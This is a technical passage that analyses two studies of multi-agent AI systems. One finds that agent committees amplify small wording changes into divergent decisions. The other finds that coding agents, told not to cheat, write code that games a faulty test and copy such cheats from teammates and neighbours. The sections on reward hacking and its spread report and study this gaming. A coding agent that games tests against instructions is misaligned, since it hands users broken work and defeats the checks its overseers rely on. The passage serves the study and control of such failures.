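In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents debate policy questions for 20 rounds and divide their support among three options in each round. Repeated runs were identical on the researchers' own hardware with all randomness removed. When the researchers changed the wording or formatting of a question without changing its meaning, the committees' preferences moved further apart as the debate went on, and the final recommendation often changed.

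Commercial models gave different results across runs even when the researchers changed nothing and set the temperature to zero. In one scenario, the gap between runs grew about 1.5-fold from round 3 to round 20 when all five agents used the same model and had no assigned roles. It grew about 2.5-fold when they had roles, and fivefold when they used a mix of models without roles. With both roles and mixed models, it grew about 2.4-fold, so diversity doesn't always add instability. Letting the agents see only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15 slowed the growth in all four scenarios tested.

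These results are compatible with those of Yazici and colleagues, who measured disagreement within a group, whereas Shimao and colleagues measured the gap between runs. Two committees can each reach full agreement, but on different options.

Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved chaos in the mathematical sense. Each committee's support always adds up to 100%, so the gap cannot grow forever and the preferences stay in bounds, but the decision becomes hard to predict. A certificate would therefore have to show that every option the committee might choose is acceptable.

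### A stable agreement to cheat

A group can also agree on something harmful. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test, so that only cheating code could pass, and instructed them not to cheat. Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. Of its agents, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when working in a team where they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

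Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing marked any work as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

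This spread would not count as a failure under a consensus proof. Give each cheating agent the value 1 and each honest agent the value 0, and let V be the average squared distance from the group's mean. V is 0.25 when half the agents cheat and zero when all of them do, so it falls as cheating spreads from half the group to all of it. To rule this out, an engineer would need a separate barrier function, such as 10% minus the share of agents that cheat.

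Labelling cheats as rejected only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record still cheated. They could still see the rejected code and learn from it how to pass the test. A trimming filter removes a suspicious value before the model sees it, and Vaid suggests testing the same approach by deleting rejected cheats from the shared record.

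### Can cheating rates serve as influence gains?

The small-gain condition needs a number for each neighbour's influence. Vaid does not calculate such gains, but the experiments provide suitable data. Let Vᵢ be the chance that agent i cheats in the next round, and suppose that each cheating neighbour adds at most γ to that chance. An agent with six neighbours then has a row sum of 6γ, which has to be below 1. In one experiment, agents saw the work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Ignoring the few who might have cheated anyway, the results give these row sums:

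| Warnings from honest agents | Agents that cheated | Row sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 of 80 | 4.6 |
| One | 12 of 80 | 0.9 |
| Two | 2 of 80 | 0.15 |

One warning appears to be enough, but 80 agents are a small sample. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 24% for one warning, which gives a row sum of about 1.5, and 9% for two warnings, which gives about 0.5. Only the two-warning result clearly meets the condition.

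Even a row sum below 1 may leave a useless bound, because agents sometimes cheat without having seen a teammate cheat. In one experiment, 14% did so after seeing six honest teammates fail the test. The small-gain bound divides this rate, which acts as a disturbance, by 1 minus the row sum. The resulting limit on each agent's chance of cheating is 140% (0.14/0.1) with a row sum of 0.9 and 16% (0.14/0.85) with a row sum of 0.15.

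The gains also change with the message and the model. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning, which gives a row sum of 4.9. None of the 84 Claude Opus 5.5 agents that saw an accepted cheat copied it, and the upper end of the confidence interval for that rate gives a row sum of about 0.26. But Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A gain measured in one setting may therefore not apply in another.

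A message can also influence an agent on later problems where it no longer appears. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next in 70% of cases, even though the second problem's record was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. Vaid found that most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. A table of gains would therefore have to include what each agent remembers.

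A measured row sum of 0.15 can't certify a network, though it is encouraging, because measured gains are only lower bounds. If the measured row sum is 4.6, that is a good reason to redesign the network before using it.
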